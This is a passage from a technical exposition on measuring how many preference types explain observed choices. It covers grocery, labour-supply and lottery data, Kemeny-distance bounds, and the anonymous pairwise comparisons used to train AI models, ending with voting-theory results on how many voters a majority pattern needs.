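However, the fifth type might explain only eight more households because few households with that preference had budgets that revealed it. Suppose 50 households share an unusual taste, but only eight of them had budgets at which their purchases conflicted with everyone else's. The first four types could then explain the other 42, and the rule would treat the remaining eight as mistakes. Liang's theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the preferences to lead to conflicting choices often enough. The milk data cannot show whether the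 eight households made mistakes or have a rare preference.

### Choosing λ

Liang's rule of thumb is to set the penalty for each type slightly above the number of mistakes the analyst expects. The penalty should therefore grow with the sample. A penalty of eight households in a sample of 500 corresponds to 80 in a sample of 5,000. If the penalty stayed at eight as the sample grew, mistakes would eventually create extra types, as they do in an exact count.

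One way to estimate the error rate is to ask people to make the same choice twice. If they choose between two dishes and have an independent 5% chance of a slip each time, their answers will differ about 9.5% of the time. This method underestimates the error rate if people remember their first answer and repeat it, and overestimates it if their tastes change in between. It cannot be used on the main Danish sample, which has only one observation per household.

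An analyst can also look for a number of types that stays the same over a wide range of penalties. In the frog's legs example, the highest penalty that gives two types is about 14 times the lowest. In the milk data, the highest penalty that gives three types is only about three times the lowest, and the ranges for two and four types are narrower still. The number of households each new type explains falls gradually, with no obvious place to stop. The choice between three, four and five types therefore depends heavily on what the analyst believes about mistakes.

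An analyst can also choose the penalty that best predicts new choices. Liang tried several penalties in two simulations in which the analyst could observe the situation behind each choice. She fitted rankings to 20 choices, used those rankings to predict 100 new choices, and repeated this ten times.

In the first simulation, a person had opposite preferences in two situations and rarely made mistakes. A single ranking predicted 47% of the new choices. In the second, a person had the same preference in five situations but often made mistakes. Using the best-fitting ranking for each situation predicted 64%. The table shows how Liang's rule performed at three penalty levels.

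| Price of a ranking, as a share of the sample | Correct predictions, two preferences | Correct predictions, one preference with frequent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 77% |
| 20% | 93% | 83% |
| 30% | 78% | 84% |

A penalty of 20% worked well in both simulations, but the best penalty for real data will depend on how common mistakes are and how much preferences differ. Choosing the penalty this way also requires observable information, such as the situation or the person's age, that links a new choice to one of the rankings. An analyst with a list of five preferences for milk can't predict what a new household will buy without some idea of which preference it has.

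## Grocery baskets and family spending: measuring how far people differ

A count of types doesn't show how different the types are. Suppose two people rank ten dishes. An analyst with enough data will count two types whether they disagree only about which of two soups is better or rank all ten dishes in exactly opposite orders.

Nor does a count show who has similar tastes, because several groupings may be equally small, as with the five invented milk households.

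Data with several choices per person allow finer measures. Seror estimates how often two people fit into the same group, and Surana puts bounds on how many pairs of options they rank in opposite orders. Castillo and Freer examine how much consistency falls when two people's choices are pooled.

### How often two people share a group

Seror's method, in its June 2026 version, has four steps:

1. Draw one choice at random from each person's record.
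2. Divide the people into groups whose pooled choices satisfy GARP. The main version uses the greedy procedure described for the Danish households.
3. For every pair of people, record a 1 if they are in the same group and a 0 if they are not.
4. Repeat with new random draws, and average the results for each pair.

The average estimates $\pi_{ij}$, the probability that persons $i$ and $j$ land in the same group. With 500 draws, its standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points. The standard error measures only the randomness of the draws, not how much the results would change with a different sample of people.

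Seror compares $\pi_{ij}$ with $\rho_{ij}$, the probability that the choices drawn from $i$ and $j$ satisfy GARP when nobody else is involved. Any two people in a consistent group are also consistent as a pair, so $\pi_{ij}$ can never exceed $\rho_{ij}$. The difference is the joint-rationality gap:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \rho_{ij} - \pi_{ij}.$$

Ann, Bo and Cy, whose three choices form a cycle, are an example. Any two of them are compatible, so $\rho$ is 1 for every pair. If the procedure takes them in alphabetical order, Ann and Bo always share a group and Cy is alone. Over the three pairs, $\pi$ averages 1/3, and the gap between $\rho$ and $\pi$ averages 2/3.

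Two people can have a large gap between them even if their tastes are the same. Of the three fruit shoppers, A's choices conflict with B's, and C could share a preference with either. A procedure that takes the shoppers in alphabetical order will always put C with A, even if C's tastes are identical to B's. But if everyone had the same preference and nobody made mistakes, they would all fit into one group and every gap would be zero. We can therefore infer from a positive gap that somebody in the population differs or makes mistakes, but not who.

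Seror measured this effect by simulating 100 people, 20 from each of five types. Each person spent a fixed share of their budget on the first of two goods, and this share ranged from 20% to 80% across the types. With one choice per person, the average gap was 0.44 for people with identical tastes and 0.54 for those whose tastes differed most. Most of the gap therefore came from conflicts with other people.

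The measure distinguishes types much better with more choices from each person. The table shows how often simulated people shared a group. The figures for different tastes follow from the ratios Seror reports.

| Choices drawn per person | Pairs with the same tastes | Pairs with different tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 5 | 37% | 11% |
| 10 | 45% | 4% |
| 25 | 89% | 0.2% |

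With one choice per person, the measure can even rate two people who spend differently as more alike than two who spend the same. Two people who both spent 20% on the first good shared a group 44.5% of the time, while someone who spent 20% and someone who spent 50% shared one 50.6% of the time. People with moderate tastes can be grouped with almost everyone, so how often two people share a group partly reflects how typical they are.

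### Grocery baskets

Seror applied the method to 480 households that shopped at four supermarkets in the American Midwest between 1991 and 1993. The data divide their food purchases into 379 categories and give monthly prices, which were the same for every household.

With one month drawn per household, the average pair of households was compatible in 99.1% of draws. When the whole population had to be divided into consistent groups, the average pair shared a group in only 37.3% of draws. The gap averaged 62 percentage points and exceeded 50 points for 97% of pairs.

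These two percentages can be reconciled. There are 114,960 pairs of households, so a conflict rate of 0.9% means about 1,000 conflicting pairs in a typical draw. That is enough to rule out a single group, even before counting longer cycles. Dividing the households into more than one group then separates many pairs that are compatible.

An average of 37% could come from a few large groups, so it doesn't imply a large number of types. If a population splits at random into three equal groups, any two people share a group about a third of the time.

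Seror notes that the gap of 0.62 is larger than the gap of 0.44 between simulated people with identical tastes. The difference between these figures does not isolate the effect of taste, because the simulation had two goods, 100 people and different budgets. Small errors may also account for much of the gap. When Seror allowed each household to waste up to 5% of its budget, the average frequency rose from 37% to 63%.

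With five months drawn per household, the average pair was compatible in 69% of draws but shared a group in only 3.7%. The gap between these frequencies hardly changed, at 0.65, because both fell by a similar amount. The gap can therefore stay almost the same even when the amount of information in the data changes a lot.

Seror also found that these frequencies were related to family size, income and age, but not to education. For example, two families with more than four members shared a group about two percentage points less often than a large family and a smaller one did. But these characteristics are related to one another, and when Seror compared only households that were alike in the other three, no relationship remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

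### Lottery choices

The method works for any kind of choice that has a consistency test. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) applied it to answers to moral survey questions from seven language models of that year. Pairs of models shared a type in 24% to 48% of draws.

In a larger application, 686 people each made about 15 choices between pairs of lotteries. A group was consistent if its members' choices contained no cycles, assuming that everyone prefers a lottery that offers better chances of winning larger amounts.

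| Choices drawn per person | Average frequency of sharing a group | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.94 |

The last two gaps are probably too large, because Seror calculated all three from the pairwise compatibility for one choice per person, 95.9%. Two people are less likely to be compatible over ten choices each than over one. In the grocery data, pairwise compatibility fell from 99% with one choice to 69% with five. The gap at ten choices is therefore at most 0.94.

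The fall in the frequency itself does not have this problem, but it could reflect mistakes as well as differences in taste, because each extra choice is another chance for a mistake that separates two people with the same attitude to risk. Seror does not interpret the results as identifying types of risk preference.

### What depends on the grouping rule

Pairwise compatibility depends only on the two people's choices. The frequency $\pi_{ij}$, and therefore the gap, also depends on who else is in the sample and on the rule for forming groups.

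Seror compared the greedy rule with three versions of a rule that repeatedly removes the largest consistent group. The versions differ only in how they break ties. In simulated data, the frequencies for individual pairs had correlations of 0.73 to 0.80 between rules. The main pattern of differences across the population was more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 between the greedy rule and the others.

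Some of the demographic results also changed with the rule. In a subsample of 300 grocery households, large families shared groups with one another less often than with other households under all four rules, and so did young households. For college-educated households, the effect was small and negative under the greedy rule but positive under the other three, so the sign of the education effect a study reports can depend on which rule it uses.

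The frequencies can reveal the underlying types if two conditions hold. Suppose there are $K$ types, and let $S$ be a table of how often a person of one type is expected to share a group with a person of another, or with someone of their own type. Seror's contrast-rank condition requires that

$$z^\top S z > 0$$

for every list of $K$ weights $z$ that sum to zero and are not all zero. With two types, let $a$ and $c$ be the frequencies within each type and $b$ the frequency between them. Using the weights 1 and −1, the condition becomes

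$$\frac{a+c}{2} > b.$$

People can share groups more often with their own type than with the other type on average, even when the reverse is true for one of the types. In the simulation, people who spent 20% on the first good shared groups with one another 44.5% of the time, and people who spent 50% did so 69.6% of the time. The average of these two rates is 57%, which is higher than the 50.6% rate between the two types.

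The other condition is that, in a large population, the frequency for each pair is close, on average, to a number that depends only on the two people's types. More random draws cannot guarantee this. For example, a rule that takes people in a fixed order might treat those near the front differently from those near the back, even if their tastes are the same. Seror assumes this condition rather than proving it for the greedy rule.

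If both conditions hold and no type is vanishingly rare, an analyst who knows $K$ can recover the types by spectral clustering, which groups people who have similar patterns of frequencies with everyone else. The proportion of people in the wrong group then approaches zero as the numbers of people and draws grow. The contrast-rank condition held in the simulation with five types, but the weakest contrast between types was about 70 times smaller than the strongest, so some neighbouring types would be hard to separate in a small sample. An analyst with real data doesn't know the types in advance, so cannot check the condition in the same way.

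### Counting disagreements between rankings

Seror's measure depends on the whole population. Surana instead compares two people's rankings directly, using the Kemeny distance, the proportion of pairs of options that they rank in opposite orders. It is 0 if their rankings are identical and 1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Choices usually reveal only part of a person's ranking, so they give only bounds on the distance between two people's rankings. The lower bound is the smallest distance between a complete ranking that fits one person's choices and a complete ranking that fits the other's, and the upper bound is the largest.

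Suppose Dana and Eli each choose among bundles x, y and z. Dana's choices reveal that she prefers x to y and y to z. Eli's choices reveal that he prefers y to both x and z.

| Pair | Dana prefers | Eli prefers | Fewest disagreements | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | 1 | 1 |
| y and z | y | y | 0 | 0 |
| x and z | x, by transitivity | unknown | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1 | 2 |

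The distance is therefore between 1/3 and 2/3. Eli and Dana disagree about one of the three pairs if his ranking is y, x, z, and about two if it is y, z, x.

With less information, the bounds are wider. If the choices had revealed only that Dana prefers x to y and Eli prefers y to x, the lower bound would still be 1/3, because both might like z best. The upper bound would be 1, because Dana's ranking might be x, z, y and Eli's might be y, z, x.

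For shopping data, Surana finds the bounds with an optimisation programme. One person may never have bought the bundles that another chose, so the programme also searches for prices at which the first person could have bought those bundles without contradicting their own choices. Every ranking it searches over could therefore come from a well-behaved utility function.

The result depends on which bundles the analyst compares. Surana uses all the bundles that either person chose, but leaves out pairs in which one bundle contains more of everything, because any two people who want more would agree about those. In the fruit example, A and B rank their own two baskets in opposite orders, but both would prefer C's basket, which has more apples and more pears than theirs. Including C's basket would reduce the distance between A and B from 1 to 1/3, although we learn nothing about their tastes from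 their agreement that it is better.

### Free time and spending in the United States

Surana applied the method to single people in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the American survey whose budgets were used for the power estimates mentioned earlier. Surana excluded couples because their decisions may reflect two people's different preferences. As in the Dutch study of working hours, each person chose between free time and spending. The analysis covered 171 people whose own choices were almost perfectly consistent, with eight observations each from 1999 to 2013.

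| Bound on the distance | Average | Median | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3.7% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Upper | 64.2% | 64.4% | 13.3% | 100% |

At least half the pairs of people could have identical rankings of the bundles compared. But no pair had an upper bound on disagreement below 13%, so the data did not show that any two people had the same ranking. Two random rankings would disagree about half the pairs of bundles on average, which is within the interval from 3.7% to 64.2%. For a typical pair of people, eight choices each are too few to distinguish nearly identical tastes from unrelated ones.

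The bounds are still useful for forming groups. Surana links any two people whose lower bound is above zero and colours the resulting conflict graph. The 171 people need 29 types. To limit how much people of the same type can differ, Surana looks for the assignment with the smallest total of upper bounds within types, whereas Cosaert assigned people using personal characteristics. The search is approximate, because finding the best assignment exactly is practical only for small samples.

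Surana then tested whether these types could predict choices made in 2015, 2017 and 2019. For each person and year, the other choices within the person's type imply a range for the share of the budget they would devote to free time. The table compares the results with those from 29 groups of people of similar ages.

| Groups based on | Average width of predicted range | Predictions that contained the actual choice |
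|---|---|---|
| Kemeny bounds | 0.40 | 77% |
| Age | 0.69 | 93% |

The ranges based on Kemeny bounds were much narrower, but they missed the actual choice more often. Width and miss rate have to be judged together, because a range from 0 to 1 would never miss but would be useless. When the narrower ranges missed, they missed by about six percentage points on average. Adding six points to each end would catch many of the misses and still leave an average width of no more than 0.52, which suggests that the Kemeny bounds do improve prediction.

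The gain may not come from measuring distance. The choices of people of the same age often conflict, whereas the 29 types separate everyone whose choices clearly conflict. Any other colouring with 29 types would also do this. Comparing Surana's types with a random colouring would show how much the upper bounds add.

Surana also used the groups to estimate whether each person was better or worse off in 2011 than in 2007, before the financial crisis. Grouping by age left 40% of people unclassified, compared with 20% for the types based on Kemeny bounds. Nobody can observe whether these classifications are correct, and some of the extra ones may be wrong, since the same types failed to predict 23% of later choices.

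### When two people are "revealed different"

Surana left out 42 of 213 people because their own choices were too inconsistent. Castillo and Freer developed a comparison that can include such people. They call two people "revealed different" if their pooled choices are less consistent than either person's own choices by more than a set allowance.

Suppose one person's choices have an efficiency index of 0.95, another's have 0.93, and the two sets pooled have 0.85. The pooled index is 0.08 below that of the less consistent person, so the two people are revealed different if the allowance is 0.07 but not if it is 0.10.

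An allowance is necessary because adding choices can lower the index, even if they all come from the same person. To estimate the size of this fall, Castillo and Freer used the experiment in which 93 people each made 50 choices between two accounts. They compared each person's full record with random halves of it. The median fall in the index was 0.01, and 95% of the falls were no larger than 0.07.

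They then counted types among 1,182 Dutch adults, who had each made 25 choices about dividing money between two assets with equal chances of paying out. Besides the efficiency index, they used the money pump index, which is based on how much money a trader could extract from someone by exploiting their contradictory choices. They also used a version of Houtman and Maks's measure, which is based on the largest consistent share of the choices.

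| Measure of consistency | Types with no allowance | Types with the median allowance | Types with the 95% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency index | 131 | 90 | 35 |
| Money pump index | 116 | 116 | 17 |
| Houtman and Maks | 248 | 176 | 5 |

The count of five is weak evidence that Dutch adults have only five attitudes to risk. The 95% allowance for Houtman and Maks's measure was 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so hardly any pair could exceed it. Even with the efficiency index, which Castillo and Freer consider more reliable, the count falls by almost three quarters between the first column and the last. The allowances also come from people at an American university, who were more consistent than the Dutch sample.

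To compare men and women, Castillo and Freer drew random samples of 500 and used the efficiency index with no allowance. Samples of men needed 48.5 types on average, samples of women 45.8, and mixed samples 54.6. If men and women had the same mix of preferences, mixed samples should not need more types than single-sex samples. They conclude that some preferences are specific to one sex and that men's preferences are more varied. They found the same pattern among 64 students who divided tokens between cash and two kinds of voucher.

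The difference in variety disappeared when choices had to respect stochastic dominance, which in this experiment means never putting more money into the more expensive of two equally likely assets. The total also fell, from 131 types to 85. A stricter standard can lower the total because it makes each person's own choices look less consistent, so pooling them with other people's choices makes less difference. For the same reason, the method is unlikely to show that two people who choose erratically have different tastes, even if they do.

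Surana calculated this measure for the American sample, using the efficiency index with no allowance. Among pairs revealed different, the lower bound on the Kemeny distance ranged from 1% to 65%, variation that a yes-or-no measure would not show. The average upper bound was 64.2% whether or not the pair was revealed different, so failing to find a difference was no evidence that two people were close.

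The two measures also differ in their sensitivity to small sums of money. In Gross's example, two people with nearly opposite tastes would count as the same even with an allowance of only 0.01. Their Kemeny distance is 1, because they rank the two baskets in opposite orders. But it would also be 1 if they had similar tastes and one of them had made a mistake costing less than 1% of the budget. The efficiency index is better at ignoring cheap mistakes, but it can miss differences in taste that cost little at the prices people faced, which the Kemeny distance is better at detecting.

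Castillo and Freer also applied Crawford and Pendakur's method to the Dutch data, treating each of the 29,550 choices as if a different person had made it, and found that eleven types were enough. Because this ignores who made each choice, one person's 25 choices can be spread across several types, and a choice can join any type it does not contradict. The count of 131 comes from comparing each person's full set of choices, which reveals many more differences between people than single choices do.

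## Comparisons from unidentified annotators: why two rankings always suffice

Castillo and Freer counted far fewer types when they ignored who made each choice. When people choose between two options at a time, ignoring who chose lowers the number of types even more, because the count can never exceed two.

AI developers collect comparisons of this kind to train models to give responses that people prefer. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Suppose a developer has a file of a million lines such as "response a preferred to response b", with no record of who made each comparison.

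### Two rankings explain any comparisons

We can take any ordering of the responses, such as alphabetical, as the first ranking and its reverse as the second. Whenever an annotator preferred a to b, one of the two rankings puts a above b, so we assign each comparison to the ranking that agrees with it. This divides the file into two groups, and each ranking rationalises its own group, so the minimum type count is at most 2.

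The minimum number of rankings is 1 if the comparisons contain no cycles, because a single ranking then agrees with all of them. Otherwise it is always 2. Two annotators who disagree about the same pair create a cycle, so one careless click among a million comparisons can raise the minimum from 1 to 2. The minimum would be 2 for annotators who agreed about almost everything, and also for annotators who chose at random.

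The proof treats every comparison as if a different person had made it. Preferring a to b fits the alphabetical ranking, and preferring d to c fits its reverse. If the data recorded that one person had made both choices, neither ranking would explain them both.

The result also depends on each choice being between two options. Larger menus can require more than two rankings, as with the ten diners who ordered ten different dishes.

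### What frequencies add

If many annotators judge each pair, the file also shows how often each response wins. Suppose the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random, so that the same mix of people judges every pair. If there are $K$ types with shares $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the proportion of annotators who prefer a to b is the total share of the types that rank a above b:

$$f_{ab} = \sum_{k \,:\, a \succ_k b} \pi_k.$$

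The random-utility test asks whether any mixture of rankings fits frequencies like these. Here we want the mixture with the fewest rankings.

Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. No mixture of one, two or three types can produce these figures:

- One type would make every frequency 0% or 100%.
- Two types with shares $p$ and $1-p$ allow only two other values, $p$ and $1-p$. The three pairs here give six: 60% and 40%, 70% and 30%, 80% and 20%.
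- With three types, any frequency between 0% and 100% is either one type's share or the total of two. If it is the total of two, the third type's share is the frequency of the opposite judgement. The first pair therefore requires a type with a share of 40% or 60%, the second requires one with 30% or 70%, and the third requires one with 20% or 80%. These three shares would have to add up to 100%, but the smallest possible total is 90% and the next smallest is 110%.

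Four types are enough. Suppose 10% of annotators rank the responses a, c, b; 20% rank them c, a, b; 30% rank them a, b, c; and 40% rank them b, a, c. Then 60% of annotators (the first three types) prefer a to b, 70% (the last two) prefer b to c, and 80% (all but the second) prefer a to c.

Three mixtures of four types fit the data, including this one. The table shows all three and the range of shares each ranking can have in any mixture that fits.

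| Ranking | First mixture | Second mixture | Third mixture | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% to 50% |
| a, c, b | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% to 30% |
| b, a, c | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% to 40% |
| b, c, a | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| c, a, b | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| c, b, a | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% to 20% |

We therefore cannot tell from the frequencies whether anyone has the ranking c, a, b, and the share of annotators who like a best could be anywhere between 40% and 60%.

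### Data that narrow the range

Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, use linear programmes to find ranges like these. They also study the case where the analyst knows the choice frequencies from every menu. With three options, these frequencies determine the share of every ranking. For example, people who choose a from {a, b} but not from {a, b, c} must have the ranking c, a, b. If 60% choose a from the pair and 45% choose it from all three, then 15% have that ranking.

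With four or more options, even the choice frequencies from every menu are not enough to identify people's rankings. In one population, half the people rank the options a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c. In another, half rank them a, b, d, c and half b, a, c, d. The two populations choose each option from every menu in the same proportions, but everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d in the first population and d to c in the second.

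*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst who sees only the overall choice frequencies from a single menu, but already knows what types exist and which options each type might choose. The analyst can recover the types' shares only if each type can be paired with a different option that it sometimes chooses. A comparison between two responses has only two options, so the analyst cannot recover the shares of three types from it alone.

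### The most rankings a table can need

With $m$ options there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. If any mixture of rankings fits the frequencies, then one with at most

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} + 1$$

rankings does too. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry. For three options the limit is four, which the example reaches. For ten options it is 46, although there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

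To see why, suppose a mixture uses more rankings than the limit. The shares must satisfy one equation for each pair, plus one so that they add up to 100%. There are more shares than equations, so we can move people between rankings without changing any frequency. We can keep moving people in the same way until one ranking has nobody left, then repeat until the mixture is within the limit.

For example, the following five types also fit the frequencies of 60%, 70% and 80%: 40% rank the responses a, b, c; 20% rank them a, c, b; 20% b, a, c; 10% b, c, a; and 10% c, b, a. Moving the 10% who rank them c, b, a to b, c, a adds ten points to the share who prefer b to c, and moving 10% from a, b, c to a, c, b takes ten away. The result is the second mixture in the table, in which nobody has the ranking c, b, a.

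Almost every table of frequencies needs as many rankings as the limit allows. With three options, each table is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each pair. The tables that any three given rankings can produce form a flat triangle. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six rankings, and the resulting triangles cannot fill the solid formed by all possible tables. *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data* (Farias, Jagabathula and Shah, 2009) proves a general version that also covers other kinds of choice data.

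The exact count therefore depends mainly on how many pairs the developer asked about. Suppose a file covers 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and no response appears in more than one pair. The maximum is then 1,001 types, and almost any set of frequencies requires all of them, even if people's tastes differ very little.

### Sampling error

Observed frequencies come from samples, which makes the exact count meaningless. Suppose there are two types, with 60% of people ranking the responses a, b, c and 40% ranking them c, b, a. The true frequency is then 60% for all three pairs. With 1,000 judgements per pair, the developer might observe 61.2%, 58.9% and 60.4%. By the earlier reasoning, matching these figures exactly takes four types. A larger sample would bring the frequencies closer to 60% but would almost never make them exactly equal, so the count would stay at four.

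Sampling error can also produce a table that no mixture fits. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, so that everyone prefers b to c. If the samples show 61% preferring a to b, 100% preferring b to c and 41% preferring c to a, the total is 202%. No mixture can exceed 200%, because a single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences.

The remedy is to allow a tolerance and look for the fewest types that match every frequency to within that tolerance. The table shows the result for the earlier example of 60%, 70% and 80%.

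| Largest error allowed | Fewest types | A mixture that achieves it | Frequencies it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 4 | Any of the three above | 60%, 70%, 80% |
| 5 to 10 points | 3 | 35% a, b, c; 40% b, a, c; 25% c, a, b | 60%, 75%, 75% |
| 10 to 40 points | 2 | 70% a, b, c; 30% c, b, a | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| 40 points or more | 1 | 100% a, b, c | 100%, 100%, 100% |

With 1,000 judgements per pair, the usual 95% margin of error is about three points, so the developer would need four types. With 100 judgements, the margin is 8 to 10 points and three types are enough. With 50, it is 11 to 14 points and two are enough. A low number of types may therefore only reflect a small sample.

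When there are many options, a tolerance can greatly reduce the number of rankings needed. Draw $T$ rankings at random from the true population and give each a share of $1/T$. By a standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, some such draw brings every pair within $\varepsilon$ of its true frequency if

$$T > \frac{\ln\big(m(m-1)\big)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 options and a tolerance of five points, 2,763 rankings are enough, while an exact fit could take 499,501. With ten options, the bound is 900 rankings, which is no help because an exact fit never needs more than 46. Farias and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting revenue from small menus, where the number of rankings needed also grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

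### When the sparsest mixture is the true one

Farias, Jagabathula and Shah call a mixture of rankings a choice model, and describe it as sparse if it uses few rankings. Let $\lambda(\sigma)$ be the share of people with ranking $\sigma$, and let $\|\lambda\|_0$ be the number of rankings with a positive share. The sparsest choice model solves

$$\min_\lambda \|\lambda\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A\lambda = y, \quad \sum_\sigma \lambda(\sigma) = 1, \quad \lambda \ge 0.$$

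Here $y$ lists the observed frequencies. For comparisons, the matrix $A$ has a row for each possible judgement, such as "a over b", and a column for each ranking. An entry is 1 if the ranking agrees with the judgement and 0 if not.

Farias and colleagues prove that the sparsest model is the true one if there is no sampling error and two conditions hold. The signature condition requires every type to make at least one judgement that no other type makes. The linear independence condition requires that no combination of the shares with small integer multipliers, not all zero, equals zero, so no two different sets of types can have the same total share. The second condition almost always holds if the shares are drawn at random from a continuous range.

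Under these conditions, a simple procedure recovers the types. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about the types and sees the following frequencies, sorted from lowest to highest.

| Judgement | Frequency | What the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|
| c over b | 21% | The first type has a share of 21% |
| b over a | 33% | Not a total of known shares, so a second type has 33% |
| a over c | 46% | Not a total of known shares, so a third type has 46% |
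| c over a | 54% | 21% + 33%, so the first and second types agree |
| a over b | 67% | 21% + 46%, so the first and third types agree |
| b over c | 79% | 33% + 46%, so the second and third types agree |

The first type prefers c to b, c to a and a to b, so its ranking is c, a, b. In the same way, the second type's ranking is b, c, a and the third's is a, b, c.

The four-type example fails both conditions. The shares of 10% and 20% add up to another share, 30%, and people with the ranking a, c, b make no judgement unique to them. This is consistent with the example having three equally sparse mixtures.

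Comparisons can identify relatively few types this way. If each type's ranking is random, a given pair has only one chance in $2^{K-1}$ of separating a particular type from all $K-1$ others, so signatures quickly become rare as types are added. Farias and colleagues show that the conditions hold with probability approaching 1 if the number of types grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of options. Data on how many people put each option in each position are more informative, and allow the number of types to grow roughly in proportion to the number of options.

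An analyst who only wants predictions can avoid choosing between mixtures. Farias and colleagues predicted the fraction of car dealership visitors who would buy one of the small SUVs on display. They used the lowest fraction implied by any mixture consistent with past sales. Their average error was about 35%, compared with 43% for multinomial logit, a standard formula for choice probabilities.

### Six rankings for an election

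Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2010), in *Sparse Choice Models*, allowed for sampling error and applied the method to an election for president of the American Psychological Association, in which 5,738 voters ranked all five candidates. They used only the percentage of voters who put each candidate in each position, such as the 28% who put candidate 3 first. Fitting such a table exactly can take up to 17 rankings, but they found six that reproduced it with an average relative error of less than 7.5%.

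Six rankings is close to the minimum. Every candidate received at least 14% of the votes for every position, which gives 25 percentages to match. Four rankings can produce at most 20 of them and would leave the rest at zero, so any reasonable fit needs at least five rankings.

Rankings can fit the table well and still give the wrong election winner. The association used the Hare system, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. Farias and colleagues report that the six rankings elect candidate 1, who also won on the full ballots, but they appear to have misread their own results. They write the largest type as 24153 and read it as ranking candidate 2 first. On that reading, the six rankings would give candidate 2 about 27% of first places, but the true figure was 14%. The percentages match the table only if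 the digits are the positions of candidates 1 to 5 in order, which puts candidate 3 first on this ballot. If the six rankings are read that way, candidate 5 wins.

The table shows how many voters put each candidate second, but not which candidate those voters put first. The Hare system depends on how first and second choices are paired, so two mixtures that fit the table equally well can produce different winners.

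### How many voters a majority pattern needs

Suppose the developer keeps only the winner of each pair and discards the percentages. A related problem in voting theory is to find the smallest number of equally weighted voters, each with one ranking, who could have produced these results. Two types can explain every individual comparison, but they cannot produce a majority cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the types differ in size, the larger one wins every disagreement, and if they are equal, every disagreement is a tie. Three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab do produce the cycle.

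McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any pattern of pairwise majority results, some group of voters produces it. For each pair in which a should beat b, add two voters. The first ranks a first, b second and the other options below them in any order. The second ranks those other options in the reverse of that order, followed by a and then b. Both voters prefer a to b, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. With $m$ options, this takes $m(m-1)$ voters.

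*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) defines a pattern's majority dimension as the smallest number of voters that can produce it. If there are no ties, this number is always odd. With an even number of voters, every majority would have a margin of at least two votes, so removing any one voter would leave every result unchanged. Work after McGarvey's by Stearns, Erdős and Moser showed that the number of voters needed to produce every pattern grows in proportion to $m/\log m$, far more slowly than in his construction.

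Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. *A smallest tournament graph that cannot be the result of 2/3-majority voting* recounts that in 1989 Gilboa found a pattern on more than 50 options that three voters cannot produce, and asked whether there was a smaller one. Shepardson and Tovey found one with eight options.

The proof that three voters cannot produce the pattern uses 20 of its 28 pairs. Any ranking agrees with the pattern on at most 13 of these 20 pairs, so three voters can supply at most 39 agreements. But the pattern requires at least 40, because each of the 20 pairs needs at least two votes. Five voters can produce the pattern.

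Patterns that three voters cannot produce are rare with eight options but soon become common as options are added. The counts in the table come from *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026). Patterns that differ only in the names of the options count as one.

| Options | Patterns | Patterns that need five voters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,880 | 96 | 1.4% |
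| 9 | 191,536 | 17,674 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 2,830,464 | 29% |
| 11 | 903,753,248 | 521,128,000 | 58% |

Shepardson and Tovey asked whether three voters can produce every pattern that some larger electorate can produce with a majority of at least two-thirds on every pair. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show that they cannot. There are 1,013 counterexamples with ten options and none with fewer. In one example with eleven options, six voters can produce the pattern by deciding every pair four votes to two, but three voters cannot produce it. A pattern can therefore need more equally weighted voters than one would infer from the percentages alone.

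For five voters, the smallest pattern out of reach is not yet known. A counting argument shows that one exists, because the number of patterns grows faster than the number of ways five people can vote. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan refined this argument in July 2026 to show that some pattern on 38 options is out of reach, and that every pattern on eleven is within reach. They also gave an explicit example with 43 options, when the smallest known before had more than 600 million. In their example the options form a circle, and each beats those at certain distances ahead of it. The distances are the non-zero remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 43. (With seven options, they would be 1, 2 and 4.)

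In September, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) narrowed the gap in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, showing that the smallest pattern that five voters cannot produce has between 13 and 22 options. They began with the 23-option version of the circular pattern, which a general-purpose solver had failed to settle in six weeks. Their own search showed in 22 hours on a laptop that five voters cannot produce it. They then found nine patterns on 22 options with the same property.

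The lower limit of 13 comes from a check of every pattern on 12 options, which showed that five voters can produce all of them, even with every pair decided by three votes to two. If a developer compares 12 responses and keeps only the winner of each pair, the results from thousands of annotators could always have come from a panel of five.

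## Comparisons from identified annotators: how a count of types could work

Two rankings can explain any anonymous file of comparisons because one person's judgments can be divided between them. If each line records who made the comparison, all of an annotator's judgments must fit the same ranking. The minimum number of types can then be anything from one to the number of annotators.

### Six annotators and four responses

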